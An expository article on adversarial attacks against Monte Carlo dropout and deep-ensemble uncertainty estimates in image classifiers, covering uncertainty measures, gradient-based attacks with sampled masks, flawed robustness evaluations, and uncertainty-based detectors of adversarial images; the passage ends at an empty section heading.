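# Attacks on Monte Carlo dropout and ensemble uncertainty estimates in image classifiers

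## How dropout and ensembles measure uncertainty, and what an attacker can change

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits or healthy and diseased retinas. The network's last step, the softmax, turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warned against reading that probability as the network's confidence, because a network can give a class a probability close to 1 for an input far from anything in its training data.

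Monte Carlo (MC) dropout and deep ensembles are two common ways to get a separate estimate of how far to trust a prediction. Both make many predictions for one image with slightly different networks and measure how much the predictions vary. MC dropout creates these networks by switching off random parts of a single network, while a deep ensemble uses several networks trained separately. The uncertainty depends on the image's pixels, as the predicted class does, so anyone who can alter the pixels can try to alter the uncertainty. Changes too small for a person to notice can make an uncertain prediction look certain, or the reverse, even without changing the predicted class.

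### From one image to many predictions

Dropout began as a way to keep networks from memorising their training data. For each training image, it sets a random selection of the network's units to zero, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. At test time engineers normally switch dropout off, scale the weights to compensate and make one prediction. Gal and Ghahramani instead left it on and ran each image through the network T times, each time with a new random mask, to get T sets of class probabilities. The average over the passes is the prediction, and the scatter around the average is the measure of uncertainty. The method requires no retraining, and the passes can run in parallel.

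Monte Carlo dropout has a Bayesian justification. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over all the weight settings that fit the data, rather than a single setting, and it predicts by averaging over that distribution. Calculating this average exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout approximates the calculation for a model called a deep Gaussian process, with each random mask acting as one draw from the approximate distribution.

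Gal and Ghahramani's illustration used LeNet, a small network, trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They rotated a picture of the digit 1 to twelve positions and ran each resulting picture through the network 100 times. The network labelled the first five pictures 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. For the least rotated picture, the classes stayed well separated across the passes. For the pictures in the middle, the probability of class 5 varied over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so a single pass could easily have returned a confident "5" for a tilted "1". They thought it sensible to ask a person to label such pictures.

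Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) describe deep ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They start several copies of one network design from different random weights and train each copy on the whole training set, shuffled differently for each. At test time, every copy classifies the image, and the ensemble's prediction is the plain average of their probabilities. They recommend using five networks. They also tried training each network on its own random resample of the data, a standard technique with decision trees, but this made the results worse. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples. As an optional step, they also train each network on slightly perturbed images. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five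 and 18.7% with ten, so most of the improvement came from the first five networks.

Both methods are meant to produce predictions that agree on familiar images and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this by training on MNIST digits and then showing the models letters of the alphabet, for which every answer is wrong. The ensemble's uncertainty on the letters rose quickly as they added members, but MC dropout stayed highly confident on some letters no matter how many passes they ran.

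In their July 2026 survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg describe MC dropout as "a widely used baseline" and deep ensembles as the field's de facto gold standard. The usual explanation for the ensembles' advantage is that networks trained from different random weights settle into different solutions. Dropout masks only produce variations on one solution, so the resulting passes resemble each other too closely. However, an ensemble of five networks requires five times the training, memory and computing of one. Gillis and Trappenberg also caution that the ensemble's lead shrinks once the single networks have well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time.

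### Five measures and three small cases

Several measures can reduce the many predictions for one image to a single uncertainty score. They differ enough that an attack can defeat one without affecting another.

Write M for the number of predictions, whether they come from passes or members, p_m(c) for the probability that prediction m gives to class c, and p̄(c) for the average of these over all M predictions. The entropy of a set of probabilities p is

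H(p) = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c).

It is zero when one class has all the probability, and largest when the classes share it equally: 0.693 for two classes, 2.303 for ten. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction, H(p̄). Expected entropy takes the entropy of each prediction first and averages afterwards:

E = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m).

Mutual information is the difference between them:

I = H(p̄) − E.

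*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) explains mutual information, a term from information theory, as how much one would expect to learn about the network's weights from being told the image's true label. If all plausible settings of the weights already give the same prediction, learning the label would add no information about them, so the mutual information is zero.

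Summed variance measures disagreement more directly. For each class it takes the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean, and then adds up the classes:

V = Σ_c (1/M) Σ_m (p_m(c) − p̄(c))².

Smith and Gal divide this by the number of classes, which changes the scale but not the ranking of images. The last measure, maximum softmax probability, is the highest class probability, max_c p̄(c), and the uncertainty is one minus that value. It takes little compute because it works with a single ordinary prediction, so it is the baseline that any more elaborate method must outperform.

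Each of the following three cases has two predictions over two classes. In case A, the predictions are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), so each is confident but they contradict each other. In case B, both are (0.5, 0.5). In case C, both are (0.95, 0.05).

| Measure | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged prediction | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.95, 0.05) |
| Predictive entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.199 |
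| Expected entropy | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.199 |
| Mutual information | 0.368 | 0 | 0 |
| Summed variance | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

Predictive entropy and maximum softmax probability depend only on the average prediction, which is the same in A and B. They therefore cannot distinguish two networks that confidently disagree (A) from two that are both unsure (B). Mutual information and variance do distinguish A from B, but they are zero for both B and C, even though the prediction is uncertain in B and confident in C.

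Researchers interpret expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, and predictive entropy as the total. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. For example, a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7 stays ambiguous however much the network has learned. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more training data could reduce it. Under this interpretation, case B would be an ambiguous image and case A an unfamiliar one. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split "a modeling convention rather than a property intrinsic to the data", and it can give odd results. Predictions of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) favor different classes, yet their mutual information is only 0.02, because each is so uncertain on its own that nearly all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric.

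Two relations among the measures matter for attacks. First, mutual information and summed variance are closely related, so a perturbation that removes one will normally remove the other. Smith and Gal replace the logarithm in the mutual information with the first term of its series expansion and obtain the summed variance; in case A the two values are 0.368 and 0.32. Second, expected entropy and mutual information are never negative and add up to predictive entropy, so neither can exceed it. If an attack pushes predictive entropy close to zero, every other measure in the table must also indicate near-certainty. The reverse does not hold, since predictive entropy can be at its maximum even when there is no spread, as in case B.

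### What people do with the number

The simplest way to act on an uncertainty score is selective prediction, in which the system answers when the score is at or below a threshold τ and abstains otherwise. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) uses predictive entropy as the score, but any of the measures would work. The next step after an abstention depends on the setting. Gal and Ghahramani give the example of a post office that sorts letters by zip code and hands the illegible ones to a clerk. In screening for eye disease, the system can refer an uncertain photograph to an ophthalmologist.

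A second use is to detect out-of-distribution images, meaning images of a kind absent from the training data, such as letters given to a digit classifier. These images should receive higher uncertainty scores than in-distribution ones. The usual measure of success is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution image scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Because this task concerns uncertainty due to gaps in the training data, benchmarks usually use mutual information or another epistemic measure for it, and total uncertainty for selective prediction.

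Researchers evaluate selective prediction by sorting the test images from least to most uncertain and accepting them in that order. Coverage is the share of images accepted so far, and risk is the error rate among them. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. The area under this curve (AURC) is the risk averaged over all uncertainty thresholds, so a lower AURC is better.

Suppose a classifier gets three images right and one wrong, so its accuracy is 75% regardless of how uncertain it is about each image. If the wrong one has the highest uncertainty, the risk after one, two, three and four accepted images is 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which averages to 0.06. If the wrong one has the lowest uncertainty, the risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which average to 0.52.

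Average selective accuracy applies the same idea to accuracy. It is the accuracy on accepted images, averaged over rejection rates, so higher values are better. In the toy example it is 0.94 for the good ordering and 0.48 for the bad one. Feng and colleagues use this measure, and other papers report it as the area under the accuracy-rejection curve.

All these areas depend only on the order of the scores. If an attacker added the same amount to the uncertainty of every image, the AURC would not change, but a clinic's system with a fixed threshold might stop answering. A good AURC under attack therefore does not prove that a deployed system still works, and a shift in the average uncertainty need not harm the ranking.

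### How well the two methods do without an attacker

In benchmarks from 2026, the extra predictions helped less than their reputation suggests. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows its results for a single ordinary network, MC dropout and an ensemble of ten. Out-of-distribution images are "near" if they resemble the training classes and "far" if they don't, as with pictures of bare textures.

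| Test | Single network | MC dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, average selective accuracy | 0.927 | 0.921 | 0.935 |
| ImageNet, near images, AUROC | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.783 |
| ImageNet, far images, AUROC | 0.779 | 0.780 | 0.820 |
| CIFAR-10, average selective accuracy | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10, near images, AUROC | 0.872 | 0.838 | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-10, far images, AUROC | 0.912 | 0.894 | 0.928 |

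The ensemble leads in every row, mostly by small margins. MC dropout beats the single network in only one of the six rows, by 0.001. The ImageNet networks were fine-tuned from pretrained weights, which probably made the ensemble's members more alike than in the original method and may have weakened the ensemble slightly.

The choice of uncertainty measure can matter as much as the choice of method. Hofman and colleagues kept the CIFAR-10 dropout network fixed and changed only the formula for spread. Mutual information distinguished CIFAR-10 images from those in CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes, with an AUROC of 0.838. The AUROC fell to 0.608 with a cruder formula that counts disagreement only when a pass predicts a different class from the averaged prediction.

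Ensembles did even worse on a large medical benchmark. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 242,000 photographs of the back of the eye and tested three models on three diseases. In all nine combinations, ranking images by maximum softmax probability from one pass gave a lower AURC than ranking them by the standard deviation across an ensemble. For glaucoma with one of the models, the AURC was 0.078 with the single-pass score and 0.106 with the ensemble score. At an error rate of 5% among accepted images, that model could handle 43.7% of the photographs by itself with the single-pass score and 17.5% with the ensemble score.

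This result doesn't quite count against deep ensembles as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues described them, because Jebeli and colleagues trained five small output layers on top of one frozen network. Output layers that share everything below them have limited room to disagree. Case B suggests another reason the ensemble did poorly. If all five output layers assign 50% to each class, the standard deviation is zero, so the system accepts the prediction among its first, supposedly safest answers, even though the probabilities favor neither class. No method could handle more than 6% of the diabetic eye images at a 5% error rate.

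Rankings also change with the kind of data. In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026), which uses recordings of brain activity rather than images, MC dropout was clearly better than deep ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Neither method is reliably ahead even before an attack, so results for an attacked ensemble or dropout network should be compared with a plain network's maximum softmax probability.

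### Changing the image within a budget

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, and an attacker can alter the image by changing each number slightly. The perturbation budget, ε, is usually the most that any pixel value may change. If values range from 0 to 255 and ε is one per cent of that range, a pixel with value 100 can end up anywhere between 97.45 and 102.55, a difference that a viewer will hardly see.

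Random changes of that size do little. What makes an attack effective is the gradient, a list with one entry per pixel that tells how fast some quantity would grow if that pixel's value went up. In the classic attack the quantity is the loss L, a number that is large when the network gives the true class y a low probability. The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, looks only at the sign of each entry. It raises a pixel by ε where the entry is positive and lowers it by ε where the entry is negative:

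x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y)).

Here x is the original image, f(x) is the network's prediction for it, and x* is the attacked image. Each pixel has a tiny effect, but the effects all act in the same direction and add up over thousands of pixels.

FGSM takes one step, and relies on the gradient at the original image still being a fair guide at the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent, PGD, drops that assumption. It takes a smaller step of size α, computes a new gradient at the new image, steps again, and after every step pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value:

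x_{t+1} = Proj(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x_t), y))).

Feng and colleagues give 10, 20 or 40 steps as standard for PGD. It therefore takes 10 to 40 times as much computation as FGSM. PGD is usually the stronger attack, so FGSM alone is a weak test of a defence.

Nothing in either formula requires the quantity to be a classification loss. Put an uncertainty measure U in the place of L, and steps along the gradient raise the uncertainty while steps against it lower it. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, write both directions as one problem, which is to find the change δ that minimises

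γ · U(x + δ), with δ inside the budget ε.

Setting γ = 1 lowers the reported uncertainty (an over-confidence attack), and setting γ = −1 raises it (an under-confidence attack). The formula no longer includes the true label y, because the uncertainty depends only on the predictions.

### The attacker's options

Ledda and colleagues connect the two directions to two kinds of damage from computer security. An over-confidence attack harms integrity, because the system keeps working but lets through things it should have stopped. Their example is a tool that counts the people in a crowd from surveillance video and tells police officers how reliable each count is. When bad light makes the count too low, high uncertainty should warn the officers to disregard it. If an attacker suppresses that warning, the officers trust a false count in a situation where overcrowding can kill people. The tool estimates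 a number rather than a class, but the same reasoning applies to classifiers.

An under-confidence attack harms availability. Suppose a doctor uses a system that marks tumours in scans, and spends extra time on the cases it flags as uncertain. An attacker who raises the uncertainty on ordinary scans creates many needless checks for the doctor, although every diagnosis may still be right. After enough false alarms, the doctor may start ignoring the flags and overlook cases that do need checking, which is also the danger of an over-confidence attack. Ledda and colleagues described this threat but focused their own attack methods on lowering uncertainty.

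How an attacker has to lower uncertainty depends on which measure the defender thresholds. Suppose an image starts in case A, where two confident networks contradict each other. If the defender uses mutual information or variance, the attacker only has to make the networks agree. Moving the image to case B does this and lowers mutual information from 0.368 to zero, but predictive entropy stays at 0.693. To lower predictive entropy as well, the attacker has to reach something like case C, where the predictions agree and are also sharp. Predictive entropy limits how large the other measures can be, so an image pushed far enough in this direction passes the thresholds on all of them. To raise uncertainty from case C, an attacker can move every prediction towards 50–50, which raises predictive entropy but leaves mutual information and variance at zero. Raising all three requires making the predictions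 disagree.

Besides lowering or raising uncertainty, an attacker can aim to reorder it across images. The attacker raises the uncertainty of correct predictions and lowers that of wrong ones until the system accepts its errors first. In the four-image example, this would raise the AURC from 0.06 to 0.52 while accuracy stayed at 75%. This aim is close to Ledda and colleagues' general definition of a successful attack. They argue that no single image has a true uncertainty to compare with the reported one, so an attack succeeds by destroying the statistical link between high uncertainty and error.

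The attacker also decides whether to change the predicted class. In most earlier work, the attacker wanted a wrong label and lowered the uncertainty so that a detector would accept it. An attack that leaves the class unchanged can be easier, because the perturbation does not have to move the image across a class boundary. It is also harder to notice, because monitoring accuracy will not reveal an attack that changes no predicted labels.

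Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the network. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the network's weights and can use them to compute the gradients that FGSM and PGD require. In the black-box setting, the attacker can at most send images to the system and read its outputs, and has to estimate the gradients from those outputs or compute them on a substitute network.

An attacker can raise or lower uncertainty across all predictions without knowing the true labels. To change how predictions rank by uncertainty, however, the attacker must know, or guess well, which ones are wrong. With MC dropout, even a white-box attacker doesn't know which random masks the defender will draw when the attacked image arrives.

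## Computing an attack through many predictions

FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of a single number, such as the loss, with respect to the pixels. When a classifier averages many predictions, the attacker has to differentiate through the average. For a deep ensemble this requires nothing new. The average is a fixed sum over M members, so its gradient is the average of the members' gradients:

∇ₓ p̄(c) = (1/M) Σ_m ∇ₓ p_m(c).

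An attacker who has the weights can compute this exactly.

With MC dropout, the attacker does not know the defender's masks and so cannot compute the gradient for them. A single layer of 100 units already allows 2¹⁰⁰ masks, which is too many to average over, so the attacker has to use a sample of masks.

### Sampling the masks

The standard technique is expectation over transformation (EOT). *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced it to solve a different problem, which was that attacked images often stopped working when the camera's viewpoint changed. EOT draws random transformations at every gradient step and optimises the average result, so that the image keeps fooling the classifier under most transformations.

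In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) applied EOT to classifiers with built-in randomness. They assumed the attacker knows the weights and the distribution of the random choices but not the choices themselves. A white-box attacker facing MC dropout has the same knowledge. The method works because the gradient of the expected prediction equals the expected gradient, which the attacker can estimate by averaging gradients over random samples. One of the defences they broke, from Dhillon and colleagues, randomises activations inside a trained network, much as dropout does. The attack reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with a perturbation budget of 0.031 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

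One PGD step with S sampled passes looks like this:

```
input: original image x, current image x_t, true class y,
       budget ε, step size α, number of passes S

for s = 1 to S:
    draw a new dropout mask          (ensemble: take member s)
    p_s = softmax(network(x_t))      with that mask

p_avg = (p_1 + ... + p_S) / S
J     = -ln p_avg(y)                 (or an uncertainty measure)
g     = gradient of J with respect to x_t, masks held fixed

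x_new = x_t + α * sign(g)            (minus, to lower J)
x_new = clip each pixel to [x - ε, x + ε] and to valid values
```

The attacker draws new masks for each step. Using the same S masks throughout would amount to attacking a small ensemble, and the resulting image might fool the network under those masks but few others.

### The loss of the average, not the average loss

The pseudocode averages the probabilities first and takes the logarithm afterwards. Doing this in the opposite order gives a different attack:

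- loss of the average: −ln p̄(y)
- average of the losses: −(1/S) Σ_s ln p_s(y)

Suppose two passes assign probabilities p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1 to the true class. The gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction is −(∇p₁ + ∇p₂)/(p₁ + p₂), which gives ∇p₁ and ∇p₂ a weight of 1 each because p₁ + p₂ = 1. The gradient of the average of the two losses is −½(∇p₁/p₁ + ∇p₂/p₂), which gives them weights of about 0.56 and 5. About 90% of the weight then falls on the second pass, which the attacker has already fooled.

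That effort is mostly wasted, because lowering the second probability to zero would take only 0.05 off the average, while lowering the first to zero would take off 0.45. Lowering the second probability from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the averaged probability from 0.5 to 0.455, and so does lowering the first from 0.9 to 0.81. But the average loss rises by 1.15 when the second probability is lowered and by only 0.05 when the first is.

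Feng and colleagues therefore recommend attacking the loss of the average prediction, at least when the loss is convex, as −ln p is. For such a loss, the average loss is never smaller than the loss of the average prediction (1.20 against 0.69 in this example), so an attacker can raise the average loss without raising the loss of the average prediction. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, point out that the two are equal when the loss is linear, as is the gap between the score of the true class and that of one fixed rival.

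The weaker version, which averages the gradients of the individual losses, is nevertheless common. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) defines its attacks this way, and the EOT routine in the attack library *Torchattacks* (2020) uses the same method. It is still better than attacking one random pass. Feng and colleagues report that Zimmermann used averaged gradients in 2019 to significantly reduce the robustness of Adv-BNN, a Bayesian network trained on perturbed images.

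The order of averaging and computing entropy also matters when the attack targets uncertainty. An attacker who lowers the entropy of each pass separately minimises expected entropy. The result may be case A, where each pass gives a confident prediction but the passes disagree on the class, so predictive entropy is still high.

The logarithm also makes the gradient estimate slightly biased, because its gradient is a ratio of two averages, and a ratio of sample averages is slightly biased even if both averages are unbiased. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) avoids this bias with special estimators.

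### How many passes per step

An attacker who samples too few masks moves the image in a direction that works for those masks but not for the defender's. Däubener and Fischer describe this geometrically for a classifier that is roughly linear near the image. Take the network that the defender happens to sample, and let the margin be the gap between the scores of the true class and a rival class. Let g be the gradient of that gap and α the angle between the attacker's direction and the direction that closes the gap fastest. The prediction changes to the rival only if the perturbation is longer than

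margin / (‖g‖ · cos α).

If the attacker's direction is 60 degrees from the best direction against the defender's sample, the attacker needs twice the minimum perturbation. At 90 degrees or more, no perturbation in the attacker's direction is large enough. Sampling more passes makes that direction less noisy and reduces the angle on average, but not to zero, because the defender's sample is random too.

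Däubener and Fischer tested this with models including residual networks (a common type of image classifier) that use MC dropout on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell as they used more passes to compute the attack. A higher dropout rate gave only a little protection. With 100 passes and a single gradient step, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 42.8% at a rate of 0.3, and from 93.7% to 47.0% at 0.6.

An attack needs more passes when the gradients of single passes agree less. Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, give the mean squared error of a gradient averaged over K samples as V/K, where V is the variance of the single-sample gradient. This error matters relative to the squared length of the true average gradient. They studied a defence that adds random noise to the image and adapts the network to that noise. The mean cosine between gradients under different noise draws was 0.43 with noise alone and 0.001,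 or almost perpendicular, after the network was adapted. If all single-sample gradients were equally long, averaging ten samples would leave a relative squared error of roughly 0.13 at a cosine of 0.43 and about 100 at a cosine of 0.001.

An evaluation with few samples can make such a defence look stronger than it is. In the version of DIGN without an added image filter, accuracy under PGD was 74.9% with 5 samples per step, 70.3% with 20 and 68.7% with 30. The effect was larger for *DRIFT* (2025), another randomised defence, where going from 5 to 20 samples lowered accuracy by about 19 points at budgets of 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, more than 6 of those points came from the increase from 10 to 20 samples, so the attack may not have reached its full strength at 20.

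Both defences make gradients diverge far more than plain noise does. Ordinary dropout training has no such aim, so MC dropout probably needs fewer samples. The two main studies of attacks on uncertainty made different choices:

| | Passes per step | Steps | Masks drawn per image | Passes to measure the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 10 | 40 | 400 | 100 |
| Ledda and colleagues | 30 | 150 | 4,500 | 100 |

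Feng and colleagues found no need for more than ten predictions per step. Taking many steps helps because each one uses new dropout masks and later steps can correct earlier errors. Ledda and colleagues took 150 steps of 0.002, although a pixel needs only about 16 steps in one direction to reach a perturbation limit of 8/255.

Whether ten passes are enough also depends on whether the attack succeeds. If it does, the model is vulnerable, however noisy the gradient was. If it fails, the model may be robust or the attacker may have used too few passes, so the next step is to try more.

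Attacks on the spread of predictions need at least two forward passes per step, because with only one pass the variance and mutual information are zero for every image, and so are their gradients.

### Why Bayesian networks looked robust

Several studies concluded that Bayesian neural networks resist attacks without any special training. Carbone and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect this. Natural images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel settings. A network that fits every point of this surface perfectly has zero loss along it, so any remaining gradient must point away from the surface. For every set of weights that fits the data this well, another set fits equally well but has the opposite gradient. A Bayesian average counts both sets equally, so their gradients cancel.

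The result holds in the limit of unlimited data and a very large network, with exact Bayesian inference and a prior that favours no particular weights. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, later gave a fuller proof for infinitely wide networks, assuming that the data lie on a flat subspace. Both papers also reported experiments with real networks, in which attacks hardly reduced accuracy on MNIST. The networks were trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and variational inference. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws weight settings almost exactly from the distribution given by Bayes' theorem, but it is too slow for large networks. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution, and MC dropout is one form of it.

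Feng and colleagues examined the published code, corrected it and repeated the attacks. The table shows percentage accuracy on MNIST, with PGD running for 40 steps.

| Training method | Attack | Reported | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | FGSM | 96.0 | 11.62 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | PGD | 97.0 | 2.19 |
| Variational inference | FGSM | 93.6 | 51.45 |
| Variational inference | PGD | 93.8 | 0.07 |

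Without an attack, the re-tested networks correctly classified 95.9% and 97.4% of the digits. So the apparent robustness came from the attack code, not the networks. Besides using the average loss, the code had two errors.

The first was applying the softmax twice. Standard attack software takes raw scores and applies the softmax to them. A Bayesian neural network has to apply it earlier, to each sampled prediction, because it averages probabilities. When the software applies it again, the probabilities become much more uniform. With ten classes, a probability of 100% becomes only 23%. This distorts the loss that the attack is meant to increase.

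The second error was numerical. These networks produced raw scores so large that the computer's limited precision rounded the gradient to exactly zero on a large fraction of the images. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns such an image unchanged. The network then classifies it correctly, and the evaluation counts this as resistance to an attack. Feng and colleagues divided the raw scores by 100 while computing the attack and then tested the attacked images on the original network.

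This is a case of gradient masking, in which images that fool the classifier exist within the budget but the gradient does not lead to them. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defences they examined relied on it. One symptom they listed is that a single-step attack does better than an iterative one, which should be stronger. Another is that a larger budget does not make the attack more successful. The reported figures show the first symptom, since accuracy was slightly higher under PGD, an iterative attack, than under the single-step FGSM for both training methods.

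Bortolussi and colleagues also reported that Bayesian networks withstood gradient-free attacks much better than ordinary networks did. Such attacks are a sensible check because masking cannot affect them. But the corrected PGD attack found images within the budget that fooled nearly every network prediction, so the gradient-free attacks probably failed because they were too weak.

Feng and colleagues doubt that the theory explains the experimental results, since finite networks evidently keep gradients that an attacker can use. They do not dispute the theory for the infinite limit.

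They found other errors in work by Zhang and colleagues (2021), who had added a penalty term when training Bayesian networks to make them more robust. Zhang and colleagues' code computed the gradient on one randomly chosen network instead of the averaged prediction. It also set the PGD step size to at least 10,000, although the whole budget was below 1. Each step therefore moved every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one end of its allowed range, so the attack could not make the small adjustments that distinguish PGD from FGSM. At a budget of 0.16, where Zhang and colleagues had claimed the largest benefit, correcting the attack reduced accuracy from 44.2% to 24.0% under FGSM and from 11.4% to 4.2% under 15-step PGD. At the more common budget of 0.3, accuracy under PGD fell from 3.6% to 0.04%.

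Another error is to leave batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, in training mode. In that mode they use the mean and variance of the current batch of images, so the prediction for one image depends on the others in its batch. At test time they should use fixed values. If a researcher runs clean and attacked images in separate batches with these layers in training mode, the network's outputs can reveal which group an image belongs to. Feng and colleagues found this fault, among others, in Smith and Gal's test of uncertainty as an attack detector. Switching the whole network to test mode doesn't solve the problem, because common software then also turns off dropout, which makes all the passes identical.

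Feng and colleagues also trained their own dropout networks. On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced accuracy from 94.1% to 4.2% with dropout and from 93.5% to 4.7% for an ordinary network of the same design. Averaging over masks gave essentially no protection to the predicted class. These figures and the re-tests above measure only accuracy, and a network that gives wrong answers under attack could in principle still report high uncertainty about those answers.

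### A checklist for sound tests

From these cases Feng and colleagues drew seven recommendations:

1. Attack the loss of the averaged prediction, at least for convex losses.
2. Make sure that the softmax is applied only once.
3. Fix the normalisation layers, but keep dropout and any other random parts switched on.
4. Monitor the gradient during the attack. When the target is accuracy, it should never vanish.
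5. Increase the budget to see whether the model breaks. If it does, look for masked gradients. If it does not, attack a single network with weights drawn from the Bayesian model, or a few fixed samples.
6. If PGD fails, try a stronger standard suite such as AutoAttack.
7. Design the attack for the whole system. If the system rejects uncertain images, attack the uncertainty as well as the prediction, as their two-stage PGD+ attack does.

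The fourth recommendation needs care when an attack targets uncertainty, because the gradient can then vanish without any programming error. If all passes agree exactly on an image, the variance is zero. Its gradient is also zero, because variance cannot be negative and is therefore at its minimum. An attacker who wants to raise the variance then has no direction to follow and has to start from a slightly altered image or raise a different quantity first.

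## Making a wrong prediction look certain

Averaging over dropout masks does little to protect the predicted class, but it could still be useful if the uncertainty estimate rose noticeably whenever an attack changed the prediction. A system could then reject the attacked images, leaving them unclassified instead of misclassifying them.

Researchers hoped that uncertainty estimates would expose adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong prediction. Such an image probably lies off the thin surface that natural images occupy, because the change means nothing to a human viewer. The training data do not constrain the network's predictions there, so dropout passes or ensemble members should disagree, as they are meant to on any unfamiliar image.

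### The early evidence

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) ran each image through a dropout network 50 times and measured the variance of the predictions. On CIFAR-10, the attacked version of an image had a higher variance than the original in 74.7% of cases under FGSM, and in over 90% of cases under two stronger attacks, one that changes only a few pixels and one that searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

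Feinman and colleagues' full detector combined the variance with a second measure, which compares the image's features in the network's last hidden layer with those of the training images. The combined detector distinguished attacked images from clean and noisy ones with an AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST and 0.86 on CIFAR-10. Feinman and colleagues did not propose a fixed threshold for the variance alone.

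In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) rebuilt the dropout detector in order to attack it. Their version flags an image when the summed variance over 30 passes is above 0.02, the threshold that later work quotes. On MNIST, it caught 96% of the images attacked with FGSM or the few-pixel method, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean images. Carlini and Wagner's account differs from that of Ledda and colleagues, who give the dataset as CIFAR-10 and say the detector rejects images below the threshold.

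Other early results were also encouraging. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, found that simple uncertainty thresholds rejected many adversarial inputs to Gaussian processes, a type of Bayesian model that gives uncertainty estimates without a neural network. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, attacked four kinds of Bayesian neural network, including MC dropout. The attacks clearly raised predictive entropy, mutual information and the share of passes that disagreed with the majority. However, they used only MNIST and FGSM, the easiest data set and the weakest attack in this literature. Random noise raised the uncertainty in much the same way, so a high score could mean either an attack or a noisy image.

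Smith and Gal tested iterative attacks on photographs of cats and dogs. They argued that a detector should use mutual information rather than predictive entropy, because predictive entropy is also high for harmless but ambiguous images. They took a large network pretrained on ImageNet, added dropout just before a new output layer and ran 20 passes per image. Under the basic iterative method, an early form of PGD, mutual information separated attacked images from clean and noisy ones with an AUROC of about 0.7.

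For predictive entropy the AUROC was only 0.07, far worse than guessing. An attacked image had higher entropy than a genuine one in only 7% of comparisons, so the network was nearly always more certain about the attacked image. Smith and Gal explained that an attack moves probability to a wrong class, and once that class has almost all the probability, the entropy is low. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy, so an attack that moves enough probability to the wrong class should defeat it too.

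A re-test did not reproduce the favourable result for mutual information. Besides the normalisation fault and the doubled softmax, Feng and colleagues found an error in the code that produced the noisy images. It clipped pixel values to between 0 and 1, although they ranged from 0 to 255. This erased most of the content and made the noisy images nearly identical, so the network had very little epistemic uncertainty about them. The test counted the noisy images as harmless, so accepting them inflated the detector's score.

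After Feng and colleagues corrected the errors, accuracy on accepted images stayed flat or fell as the detector rejected more of them, which is no better than rejecting at random. With a working detector, accuracy would have risen. Mutual information did no better than predictive entropy. Feng and colleagues measured selective accuracy rather than AUROC, so their results are not directly comparable with the AUROC figures.

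### How uncertainty rises and falls across the class boundary

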